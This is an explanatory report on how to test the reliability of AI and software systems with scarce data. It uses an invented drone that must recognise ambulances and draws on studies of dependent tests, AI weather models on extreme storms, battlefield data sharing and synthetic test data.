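All these calculations assume independent tests. Suppose the hypothetical drone met its 60 medical vehicles in six convoys, each with ten identically marked vehicles in the same light. If the function always got either all ten right or all ten wrong, the record would contain only six independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 4.9% to 39%.

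Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a simple model of dependence between test results. Its two parameters are the system's overall failure rate and the probability of failure immediately after a failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent, and if the second is higher, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case, every result is the same as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole test, however long it is.

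This extreme case matters even if an assessor does not believe in it. Salako and Zhao considered assessors with a 5% prior probability that successive results were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessors' conservative confidence in the claim rose to a peak, then fell towards zero. If they had assumed independence, their confidence would have kept rising towards certainty.

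The table applies the model to the invented drone. The assessor is again 75% sure that the miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower. The last column allows for a 1% probability that results are positively correlated.

| Encounters without a miss | Confidence in the claim if tests are independent | Confidence with 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76% | 76% |
| 2,050 | 95% | 94% |
| 5,500 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
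| 20,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

Under this method, 50,000 successes without a miss can support a reliability claim less than 5,500 do. A function that misses 1 in 10,000 would be expected to miss about five times in 50,000 independent encounters, and would have less than a 1% chance of never missing. An assessor who sees no misses therefore has reason to suspect that the encounters may all have been easy, or that whoever checked the results may have overlooked misses. The true miss rate could instead be far lower than 1 in 10,000, but the assessor's stated belief doesn't include a probability for that, and the method assumes the worst case. More tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the tests were varied and that the checking worked.

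A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the limit an assessor can claim for the failure rate. Salako and Zhao considered a system that had passed 100,000 tests. If the assessor was certain the tests were independent, they could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the limit rose to 1 in 10.

The results are better for a system that might have no faults, such as simple reactor protection software, because a perfect system would also explain an endless run of successes. Even so, an assessor who starts 70% sure that the software is perfect, with a 5% doubt about independence, can never exceed about 93% confidence. Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software based on machine learning to be free of faults, and the invented drone's function has already missed three vehicles on the range.

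Surprisingly, a few failures can help an assessor become more confident. One failure among many successes rules out the extreme case in which every test gives the same result, so the assessor's confidence can approach certainty after enough further successes. But each extra failure greatly increases the number of successes needed, and consecutive failures increase it further.

Salako and Zhao also found that testing can be futile when the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system. Suppose an assessor is 40% sure that the invented drone meets its target but 50% sure that its results are positively correlated, and the test produces a few isolated misses. In the worst prior, all 40% goes to systems whose results are always the same. The isolated misses rule those systems out, so the assessor's confidence in the claim drops to zero and stays there, however many successes follow.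 Before paying for a long test, the assessor should check whether any plausible result could support the claim. If none could, the money would be better spent on evidence about the design or on making the tests more varied.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

The type of failure can change the calculation too. Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a self-driving car's safety monitor that can fail either by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. Their assessor was initially 90% sure that the monitor's total failure rate was no more than about 1 in 10 billion decisions. The monitor then made about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions followed by a single failure, which reduced the assessor's confidence. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many more correct decisions would bring that confidence back to 95%.

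The method required about 10¹³ tests when the record showed the type of failure. It required about a thousandth as many when the record showed only that a failure had occurred, so an assessor using that less detailed record would declare the monitor safe much too soon.

The difference arises because a sceptical assessor can suppose that a good monitor would almost never make the type of error it has just made. The assessor can't take this possibility into account if the record doesn't distinguish types of error. Salako and Muhammad obtained 10¹³ by assuming that each type of error had a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Without a minimum for each type, the assessor can't exclude a good monitor that never makes that type of error, so no number of further successes is enough.

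When the type of a failure is unknown, the recommended approach is to do the calculation for every possible combination and use the lowest result. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two needless brakings, two missed ones, or one of each. If there have been no failures, not knowing the type makes no difference. For the hypothetical drone, testers should record misses and false alarms separately from the first encounter, because they may not be able to work out the types later.

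### Assumptions that scarce data breaks

Ladkin and Littlewood warn against simply "plugging in the numbers" from a system's operating history. The failure-free formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the inputs have the same distribution as in future use, the probability of failure stays constant and someone detects every failure. Scarce data makes each condition harder to meet.

Observations in a small record are often not fully independent because they come from a few days, places or units. Recording more vehicles from the same convoy increases the sample size but may add little information.

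Inputs must also occur in the same proportions in testing as in use, unless testers deliberately choose hard cases and correct for it, as in importance sampling. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test distribution be "not merely similar; but identical" to the one in use. Suppose the invented drone never misses a medical vehicle by day but misses 5% of them at night, and a tenth of its encounters will be at night. Its overall miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, yet it will pass a daytime test of any length. When few real encounters have been observed, testers don't know what fraction will be at night.

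Even a long operating history that seems relevant can leave out a condition that matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Its earlier operating hours would not have revealed this dependence if the signals had always been available.

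The system also has to stay the same throughout testing, which is difficult when evidence arrives slowly. If the invented drone took a year to collect its 60 encounters, it would need about 50 years to collect 2,995, and the developer would have retrained the function many times by then. A low rate of real encounters is one reason to deploy a system in stages.

Undetected failures weaken the reliability claim that testing can support. If checkers notice only half of the invented drone's misses, 2,995 encounters with no recorded miss support a limit of 1 miss in 500 encounters, rather than 1 in 1,000. Assessors therefore need to test the checking as well, for example by planting known misses in the records and counting how many the checkers find.

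### Decisions that need only a modest rate

Butler and Finelli's argument applies to extremely low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that testers can demonstrate less extreme rates for some software, and that even a rough figure can improve decisions about the whole system. Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives the example of a system that fails if component C fails, or if the software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails 1 time in 100 and C 1 time in 100,000.

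Suppose a system fails if software components A and B both fail, or if component C fails, which happens about 1 time in 100,000. If testing can justify only a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each software component, A and B will fail together about 1 time in 10,000, assuming independence. That is ten times as often as C fails, so engineers should work on A and B first. An estimate of the software's failure rate to within a factor of ten is enough to show this. Engineers sometimes assign the software an implausibly low failure rate instead, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to cause almost all the risk, so they spend their money on improving C.

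Ashmore also shows that running a large number of tests need not take long. For 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a million, the formula requires about 4.6 million tests. His team's automated equipment ran 320 tests per second on each processor core while checking a control algorithm already in service. At that rate, a 32-core computer would finish in under eight minutes. If the software has a small enough range of inputs, testers can try them all instead of estimating a failure rate.

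He accepts that these methods will not suit all software, because the tests must resemble real use and a program must be able to judge the results automatically. Both conditions are hard to meet for the hypothetical drone. Its camera can produce far too many different images to test them all, and processing images faster doesn't provide more real encounters with ambulances. A simulator can produce millions of encounters, but the formula then gives a failure rate for the simulation, not for real use.

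Changing the design may make the requirement easier to test. Littlewood considers a complex main system with a backup so simple that engineers might be able to prove its design has no faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the two together fail no more than once in a million demands. The calculation makes the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup always fails when the main system does. It also assumes that failures of the main system are independent of whether the backup is imperfect, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The approach works only if a simple component can do the essential safety task. Nobody has a simple, provable rule for recognising an ambulance, although a rule that blocks all targets near a listed hospital could protect some ambulances.

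The invented drone's operator could be another safeguard. If the operator caught 9 in 10 of the vehicles the function missed, the function could miss 1 in 100 and the two together would miss only 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes 299 encounters without a miss, a tenth of the original number. Testers would have to measure the operator's success on the vehicles the function misses, because mud that hides an emblem from the function may hide it from the operator too. They would also need at least 239 more encounters, drawn from conditions like those in which the drone will be used.

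## Using real data from other places, exercises and past events

The developer of the hypothetical drone has 60 real encounters and would need 2,995 without a miss. Before making artificial data, they can look for real records from other places, earlier dates or exercises. None of these records will be of the finished drone meeting ambulances in the campaign ahead, so each needs a transfer argument, which gives reasons to expect a result from one setting to hold in another. The table lists the main substitutes, roughly from closest to most remote.

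| Substitute | Example for the invented drone | What the developer must argue |
|---|---|---|
| The same event elsewhere | An ally's recordings of ambulances in another war | The vehicles, cameras and weather are similar, and so is the mix of easy and hard cases |
| Exercises and staged trials | Hired trucks with red crosses on a test range | People and vehicles behave as they would in war |
| Near misses | Encounters in which the label "protected" appeared only at the last moment | Near misses have the same causes as misses, and someone records them all |
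| Older versions of the system | Flights with last year's software | Nothing that has changed since affects the result |
| Expert judgement | A medical officer's estimate of how often mud hides an emblem | The experts have been right about similar questions |

The order can vary from case to case. For example, if the developer has changed only a menu since last year, a flight with last year's software may be closer to the finished system than any staged trial.

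Suppose an ally supplied recordings of 1,000 encounters and the invented drone's function missed none of them. If they all counted in full, the developer would have 1,060 encounters, enough to support a miss rate of at most about 0.28%, which is still almost three times the claimed limit. But they might not count in full. If the ally's ambulances are white and those of the developer's own army are green, the recordings are weak evidence of how often the function would miss green ones.

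Staged trials let testers choose conditions that the real record lacks, such as mud or dusk. But a hired driver on a test range doesn't drive like someone carrying wounded soldiers under fire, and the crews in the Aegis trials could tell when a test was about to begin. If testers stage all 200 encounters with the same four hired trucks, the test covers only four vehicles, however many times the drone flies past. A miss on the range is stronger evidence about war than a success, because if the function misses a clean truck on a calm day, the developer has to explain why it would do better in war.

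Near misses are occasions when a system almost failed, or failed harmlessly because something else intervened. They are useful because they are more common than harmful failures. Suppose that in 6 of the 60 real encounters, the invented function applied the label "protected" only in its last few images. If 1 in 100 of these late cases ended with no label at all, the overall miss rate from this cause would be 1 in 1,000. But the developer has no data to support the 1 in 100 figure, because the function applied the label in all six cases. The calculation also leaves out failures that come without warning, such as a type of emblem that the function cannot recognise at any distance.

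### The T-7A and its prototype hours

The T-7A is a jet trainer that Boeing is developing for the US Air Force. It is an ordinary aircraft, but its test programme shows how a developer can lose hundreds of hours of evidence when a design changes. Boeing planned to do much of the testing with two prototypes that it expected to be close to the production design, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Test T-7 Aircraft Could Help Air Force Make Up for Data*. By the end of September 2024, Boeing had flown them for 548.5 hours.

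DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* excludes all those prototype flight hours from the final evaluation because the prototypes differ substantially from the aircraft that the Air Force ordered. Boeing was still working on the escape system, the flight-control software and the aircraft's behaviour at high angles of attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted thousands of design changes since 2018. The Air Force had flown only 46.9 hours in the newer aircraft, less than a tenth of the prototype hours. It later ordered four more test aircraft, bringing the test fleet to nine.

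In its 2025 update, DOT&E planned to report on the early developmental tests to inform the decision to start production, but repeated that it would not use prototype data in its final evaluation. The invented drone's developer could likewise use last year's flights to decide what to test next, without counting them towards the 2,995.

Aircraft engineers can sometimes reuse test data by arguing that the relevant part has not changed. For example, braking tests on a prototype should remain informative if the later aircraft has the same wheel brakes, weight and landing speed. This argument is much harder to make for a learned function, because a developer cannot point to the part that recognises red crescents and show that retraining left it unchanged.

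Recognition software has an advantage over an aircraft because the developer can replay the 60 recorded encounters through each new version and check whether it still labels every ambulance as protected. Replay is less useful for software that steers, because a new version would have flown a different path and recorded different images. Even for recognition, the recordings become a weaker test if the developer replays them after every change and keeps whichever version passes.

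The T-7A programme also shows how expert judgement can identify what needs fixing and testing without replacing the tests. Air Force operational testers followed the design from early on and wrote five reports with 41 recommendations, of which 37 were still open in 2024. DOT&E agreed with their assessments but still found the data insufficient to judge the aircraft's effectiveness.

Experts' estimates are most reliable for things they have often seen, such as how dirty ambulances get in spring. Hardly anyone has the experience to distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. An assessor can test experts with questions whose answers are already on record, then give more weight to those whose "90% certain" ranges contain the right answer about 90% of the time. The experts' combined opinion can serve as the starting belief for conservative Bayesian inference. It should be formed carefully,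 because it strongly affects how many encounters the developer then needs.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

In March 2026, Ukraine's government adopted a resolution that lets foreign partners and Ukrainian companies train AI models for unmanned systems on data from its war with Russia. According to *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026), the data includes millions of annotated frames (images with labelled objects) from tens of thousands of combat flights. The ministry already uses the data to train software in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, to find ground and air targets.

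Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain signed an agreement on 24 August 2026 that made it the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs, Ukraine's platform for battlefield data. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors collected the data, and the images show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, quotes a defence source who said that Britain might use the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Of the first two joint projects, however, one will turn fibre-optic cables into sensors and the other will develop low-power chips for unmanned systems.

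In September, Ukraine offered up to 12 British companies access to 5 million frames of real combat (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). In November, Denmark signed a letter of intent that includes access to the Avengers Labs platform (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

Partners train their models inside the platform, without direct access to the sensitive databases, and Ukraine selects data to suit each task. Davlikanova, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), cites a Ukrainian specialist's example of a company that wants to intercept Shahed attack drones. The company would need thousands of images of Shaheds from different angles, but none of tanks or trenches.

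This arrangement protects Ukraine's secrets but makes independent checking harder. A tester who can't look through the images can't tell whether the labels are right, or whether the training and test images came from the same flight. The platform's operators could set some flights aside, run the finished model on them and give the tester only the counts of hits, misses and false alarms. The tester would then depend on the operators to choose those flights properly.

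Ukraine's ministry reports that a detection system trained on the platform processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all targets in real time. Rozouvan doesn't give a false-alarm rate or explain how the ministry counted the targets that the system missed, so the 70% figure is hard to compare with a claim like the invented drone's. Still, the system misses 3 targets in 10, which shows that a large supply of combat data doesn't guarantee high reliability.

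A model that works well in Ukraine may do worse in another war because the objects look different. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and CEPA warns that a model trained on older images may not recognise the result as a tank. Ukraine's continual updates help with this, but they don't help a country whose future opponent has different vehicles and habits. A more basic problem for the invented drone is that a function might learn from the images what tanks look like but have few ambulances to learn from, since neither Antoniuk nor Rozouvan lists medical vehicles among the objects in the data.

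Sensor images also vary with distance and season. With the same camera, a vehicle that fills 1,100 pixels from 300 metres away fills only about 100 from 1,000 metres, and a small emblem may no longer be visible. In infrared, a warm engine stands out against frozen ground, but on a summer afternoon the ground may be nearly as warm as the vehicle. The archive may also contain too few images from the places where jamming is heaviest, because a drone that loses its video link to jamming may send back no images of what it was flying over.

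Developers can investigate some of these concerns using the Ukrainian data alone. They could train a model on summer flights and test it on winter ones, or exclude all flights over one part of the front from training and test the model on those. A large drop in performance between two seasons of the same war would be a strong reason to doubt that the model is ready for a different war. A small drop would be encouraging, but it would not show how the model would handle equipment absent from the archive.

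### Removing the strongest storms from training

A held-out test can leave a season or a region out of the training data. A tester can also leave out the most extreme events and then test the model on them. The result shows how the model might handle an event more severe than any on record. Weather researchers can run this test properly because they have decades of global data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is too rare to appear in the record. They trained the model on data for 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower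 in stronger storms.

The researchers prepared five training sets. From one, they removed every global snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, and about a quarter of the data. A model trained on this set might do badly simply because it had less data, so they made a control set by removing the same number of snapshots at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set, from different random starting points. Each of the 25 copies took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

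They then tested the models on all 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong storms kept | About the same |
| All with strong tropical storms | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
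| Those with strong storms in the western Pacific | Much better than with no strong storms; for 3 of 13 Pacific storms, about as good as with full training |
| Those with strong storms in the North Atlantic | Much better than with no strong storms, when tested on Atlantic storms |

The models that had never seen a strong tropical storm could forecast the first day of strengthening. As the pressure approached 988 hPa, the limit of their training data, the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than this, the models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from the fully trained models and almost all those from the control fell below 970 hPa, but all the forecasts from the models trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa. Anyone relying on them would have prepared for a moderate Category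 3 storm, with no sign in the forecasts that they were wrong.

The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker storms and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so these ordinary scores did not reveal the problem.

Keeping strong storms from another ocean in the training data made a large difference. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that every Pacific test storm would strengthen, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. These models were usually not as good as the fully trained ones, perhaps because they were trained on fewer strong storms. Western Pacific storms accounted for about half of the snapshots removed from the global set, compared with about 9% for North Atlantic storms.

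The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but they did not help, so similarity in a single measurement was not enough. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their low pressure often comes with light winds. Records from elsewhere therefore helped when the same physical process had produced them. For the invented drone, this is a reason to prefer an ally's recordings of real ambulances, which get dirty in the same ways, over a larger collection of red crosses on hospital roofs.

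The experiment is convincing because of its control, but it covers one fairly old model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but accept that models might learn some kinds of extremes from weaker examples.

In April 2024, GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted a storm over Dubai with more rain than any in its training data for that area, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Rainfall around the city averaged 60 mm in 12 hours, and GraphCast had predicted 55 mm five days ahead, although the local maximum in the training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found many similar storms in the training data from other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, with as much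 rain or more. They argue that GraphCast learned from those storms, which they call translocation, and did not extrapolate from weaker rain near Dubai. In support, they show that its Dubai forecast draws on conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. GraphCast also did poorly on the five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms in 2020–2023, all above 90 mm. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because retraining GraphCast without the similar storms to test it would have cost too much.

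Another AI model, FuXi, forecast less than 33 mm for the same storm. A single success or failure can therefore depend on the choice of model. A storm that breaks a local record is also a weak test of extrapolation unless someone has searched the rest of the training data for similar events. The same caution applies to Hong Kong's four extreme rainstorms of July and August 2025. *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (Chan and Kwok, 2025) reports that global AI models captured two major ones, including in forecasts made a week ahead.

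### Record heat, cold and wind

AI models can be tested on unprecedented extremes without retraining if those extremes occur after the training data ends. Zhang and colleagues compared AI models with a physics-based model on records set in 2018 and 2020. Their 2020 data included 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, in addition to the heat records. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, mainly because the forecasts were too mild, as if loosely capped near the highest value in the training data. The physics-based model's errors grew much less, and hardly at all for cold records. The AI models also tended to make mistakes on the same events, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

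Scoring a model only on events that turned out to be extreme can reward exaggeration, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicted record heat every day would score well on the days when records were broken. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the old record, and the physics-based model still did better.

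Wessel and colleagues have since revised this result for heat. Their comparison of forecast ranges for 2022 favoured AI, but they also found that the result depended on which temperature dataset they treated as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases over land that year, and the starting conditions of the European weather centre's operational forecasts contained 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI systems lost most of their lead, and the physics-based system was better at predicting records for some times of day.

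Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. At these stations, 50–52% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI systems' ranges, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based system. This result favors the AI systems, although both miss rates are much higher than in the main comparison. The researchers say their results do not rule out that the AI systems have difficulty extrapolating, but show that any such difficulty did not make the AI forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

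The newer AI systems have a mixed record on tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared them with the range of forecasts from the European centre's physics-based system. In 2025, the best AI system forecast location better for about 90% of 41 storms, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based system came closer. A system can also forecast location well on average but fail in rare cases. Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

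*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 published studies and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. But only a few of the studies covered such events, and almost all of those tested AI models that issue a single forecast. The review excluded preprints, including the comparison by Wessel and colleagues. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing AI models that issue ranges of forecasts.

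For record heat, the better evidence now favours AI systems that give a range of forecasts. No one has yet made the same comparison for record cold and wind, so the physics-based model keeps its lead there for now. In none of the 2026 studies did researchers retrain a model without the strongest events in its training data, so the studies don't overturn what Sun and colleagues found about cyclones. A forecasting service could reasonably use AI to predict a storm's path and keep a physics-based model to check the storm's strength. Messori and colleagues found that combining the two approaches often brought sizeable improvements, for example when machine learning was used to correct a physics-based model's output.

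### Splitting data by event

A held-out test is fair only if none of the test events appear in the training data. Suppose the invented drone's developer wanted to use some of the 60 real encounters for training and the rest for testing, and that each encounter produced 200 images, for a total of 12,000. If a program randomly assigned 80% of the images to training, every encounter would have about 160 images in the training set and 40 in the test set. The function would then be tested on images of the same vehicles it was trained on, taken a fraction of a second before or after the training images.

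If the system made no mistakes on the 2,400 test images, a careless calculation would support an error rate below about 1 in 800. The proper method is to assign whole encounters to either training or testing, in this case 48 and 12. Twelve test encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below about 22%. The careless figure is about 180 times lower, but the developer has learned nothing more about new ambulances.

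Splitting the data by image can also hide a serious fault. If a function memorised the vehicles in its training images but missed 1 in 10 of those it had never seen, it would still get an almost perfect score. Splitting by encounter could reveal the fault, but with only 12 test encounters, the function would still have a 28% chance of detecting every vehicle.

Weather data has the same problem, because a storm changes only partly between one six-hour snapshot and the next. Sun and colleagues trained on data up to 2015 and tested on storms from 2018 onwards, so no storm could appear in both. They also had to remove the two snapshots before each strong storm from the training data, even though the storm was still weak in some of them. The model was partly trained to predict two steps ahead, so it would have been shown the strong storm as the correct answer for those snapshots.

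Results need the same care as training data, because forecasts of the same storm are not separate pieces of evidence. Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts with each set of models by varying the starting conditions, but these covered only 20 storms. Chalumeau and colleagues averaged their location scores within each storm before averaging across storms, so that long-lived storms would not dominate. With 41 storms, a success rate of 90% has an uncertainty range of about 77% to 96%. Treating thousands of individual forecasts as separate evidence would make that range far too narrow.

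Which data to hold out for testing depends on the claim. If the invented drone will meet new vehicles from units it has already seen, holding out whole encounters may be enough. If it will meet new units, the developer should hold out whole convoys, because vehicles in a convoy often share the same paint, mud and light. For a claim about a new region, the developer should hold out every recording from at least one region.

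With so few records, holding out a large share for testing leaves little for training. If the 60 encounters came from six convoys, the developer could instead train on five convoys and test on the sixth, repeating this until each convoy has served once as the test. Every encounter would then contribute to the result, but the encounters would still come from only six convoys. The six scores would also come from six slightly different functions, none of which would be the one the developer finally releases.

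## Making synthetic and red-team test data

Even with an ally's recordings, the hypothetical drone's developer might have no record of a medical vehicle under netting at night, or of one driving past while an enemy jams the drone's sensors. Someone has to create those cases, using synthetic data, which is generated rather than recorded, or red-team data, which comes from people or programs trying to make the drone fail.

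*Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security* (Mantellassi, 2024), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), states that armed forces use synthetic data mainly to train AI, but can also use it to test their systems against simulated attacks. Data that is good for training is not always good for testing. A crude picture of an ambulance is good training data if it improves the finished function, but it is good test data only if the function's response to it reliably predicts how the function would respond to a real ambulance.

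### How to make a case nobody has recorded

Altering a recording is the smallest step away from real data. A tester can take one of the 60 real encounters and darken it, blur it or put mud over the emblem. Everything else stays the same, so if the function recognised the ambulance in the original but misses it in the altered version, the alteration must have caused the miss. The artefacts, or telltale flaws, come from what the tester leaves out. Darkening a daytime image doesn't switch on headlights or add the grain of a camera working in low light. Altered copies also keep the vehicle and background of the original. Fifty alterations of each encounter would give 3,000 cases, just over the 2,995 that the claim needs, but they would still show only the vehicles from 60 encounters.

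Rendering gives testers more freedom because they build the scene from three-dimensional models, choose the materials, lighting and camera position, and have a graphics program draw it. The program places the vehicle, so it can label the image automatically. To decide where vehicles and people go, testers can use an agent-based model, in which simulated people follow rules of behaviour and interact. Deng (2023), in *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, suggests using such models for scenes that cameras seldom record, such as people standing on roofs to escape a flood. Rendered scenes tend to be too clean. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, warn that simulators often omit sensor delays and changes in light, and that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real conditions.

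Generative models learn from example images and produce new ones, usually from a written description. Testers control the description but not the exact image, so a person has to check each image and its label. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, used one called FLUX to make backgrounds that looked like thermal images. FLUX was designed mainly for visible light, and some of its pictures had heat in the wrong places or patches that looked like ordinary photographs. Discarding these left 1,362 backgrounds from 1,751 source photographs. FLUX also tended to produce an overly smooth signal, so the researchers added noise and blur to some of the finished scenes.

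Liiv and colleagues then rendered drones in front of these backgrounds and made them glow more strongly where the background was dark, to keep enough contrast. This is reasonable for training, but a test set made the same way would contain few low-contrast drones, which a detector is probably most likely to miss.

A red team chooses each test case based on the results of earlier ones. Whoever commissions the team controls its goal, its time and the methods it may use, but not which conditions it ends up testing. If the team paints a real truck and films it with the drone's own camera, the images have no rendering flaws, but the cases are still biased toward what the team knows how to do. Part of the work can be automated. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes plans at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)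 for software that would recommend which attacks to try, based on information about an AI system. Other software searches a simulator for failures.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

The 40 misses in the invented drone's 10,000 simulated encounters may point to a real weakness. Testers can look for what the misses have in common, then stage the same situation on the range with a real vehicle and camera. If the function misses the real vehicle too, the weakness is real, and the developer can start fixing it without knowing the failure rate. If the function keeps recognising the real vehicle, an artefact in the simulated images may have caused the misses.

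The simulated miss rate of 0.4% is much harder to interpret, because whoever set up the simulator chose how often each condition occurred. Suppose 1,000 of the simulated encounters had muddy emblems at dusk and all 40 misses were among them, a miss rate of 4% in that condition. If 2% of real encounters are like that, the overall miss rate is 0.08% and the drone is within its limit. If 20% are, the overall rate is 0.8%, eight times the limit.

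Both figures assume that real mud at dusk makes the function fail as often as simulated mud does. To get a real failure rate from synthetic tests, an assessor therefore needs to know how common each condition is and how closely the simulated miss rate in each condition matches the real one. Officials have to consider that match before accrediting a simulator for this purpose.

Some developers deliberately distort the mix of conditions. In domain randomisation, they vary the lighting, textures and backgrounds so widely that the model learns to ignore them. Liu and David cite object detectors that did better after this training than after training on real data alone. However, the failure rate on such images doesn't estimate the failure rate in any real place. Nor does passing every synthetic test rule out failures on things the simulator doesn't draw. For example, if it draws only red crosses,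 the tests can't detect that a function misses red crescents.

### Training and testing on the same generator

Suppose the invented drone's developer trains the recognition function on rendered ambulances, then tests it on new images from the same program. The program draws every red cross with slightly sharper edges than a real camera would record. The function may come to rely on those edges, since they mark an ambulance in every training image. It will then do well in the test but may fail in the field. The test is circular and can't expose the program's faults, because they appear in both the training and test images. Deng notes that sophisticated machine learning models often learn to exploit small discrepancies between synthetic data and the world.

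Detectors trained only on synthetic images can perform poorly on real ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) tested a military object detector on 449 real images using mAP50, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The detector scored 26.6 after training on rendered images alone, 62.9 with 8 real images per class, and 83.1 with 24. Testing on more rendered images could have hidden the problem completely. Liiv and colleagues also found that detectors trained only on synthetic thermal images did poorly on real ones, and that even small amounts of real thermal imagery improved them substantially.

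Synthetic data was of some use in both studies. Adding images from a generative model to the 8 real ones raised the military detector's score by about 8%. The researchers could measure that gain because they kept real images for the test.

Generating test data with a second generator is better than reusing the first, provided that the two have different faults. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the gap between synthetic and real results to differences in object appearance, environmental conditions, sensor characteristics, backgrounds and scene composition. Two generators can share such faults. For example, a renderer and a generative model may both produce spotless ambulances, because most photographs and 3D models show them clean.

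Quality control can introduce another kind of circularity. If a screening program rejects any image in which it can't find the requested ambulance, it removes images that the function under test might also fail on. Human reviewers may do the same when a real but unusual vehicle looks implausible to them. It would be safer to keep the rejected images and have someone check a sample.

### Synthetic scores compared with real ones

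Running the same systems on real and synthetic images directly tests whether the synthetic test is a good guide. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) did this for drone cameras in two separate cases. They asked whether a buyer would choose the same system using the synthetic test as using the real one.

In the first case, four AI systems had to find debris on roads. The researchers took frames from real drone videos and had an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, add debris to them. An AI model screened the results, a person reviewed each image, and annotators drew boxes around the debris and checked one another's work. The researchers then compared the systems' results on the finished set of 200 synthetic images with their results on 76 real ones. They used neither set for training. All four systems scored lower on the synthetic images but ranked in the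 same order. The best system also stayed the best when the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 76 synthetic images to match the size of the real set.

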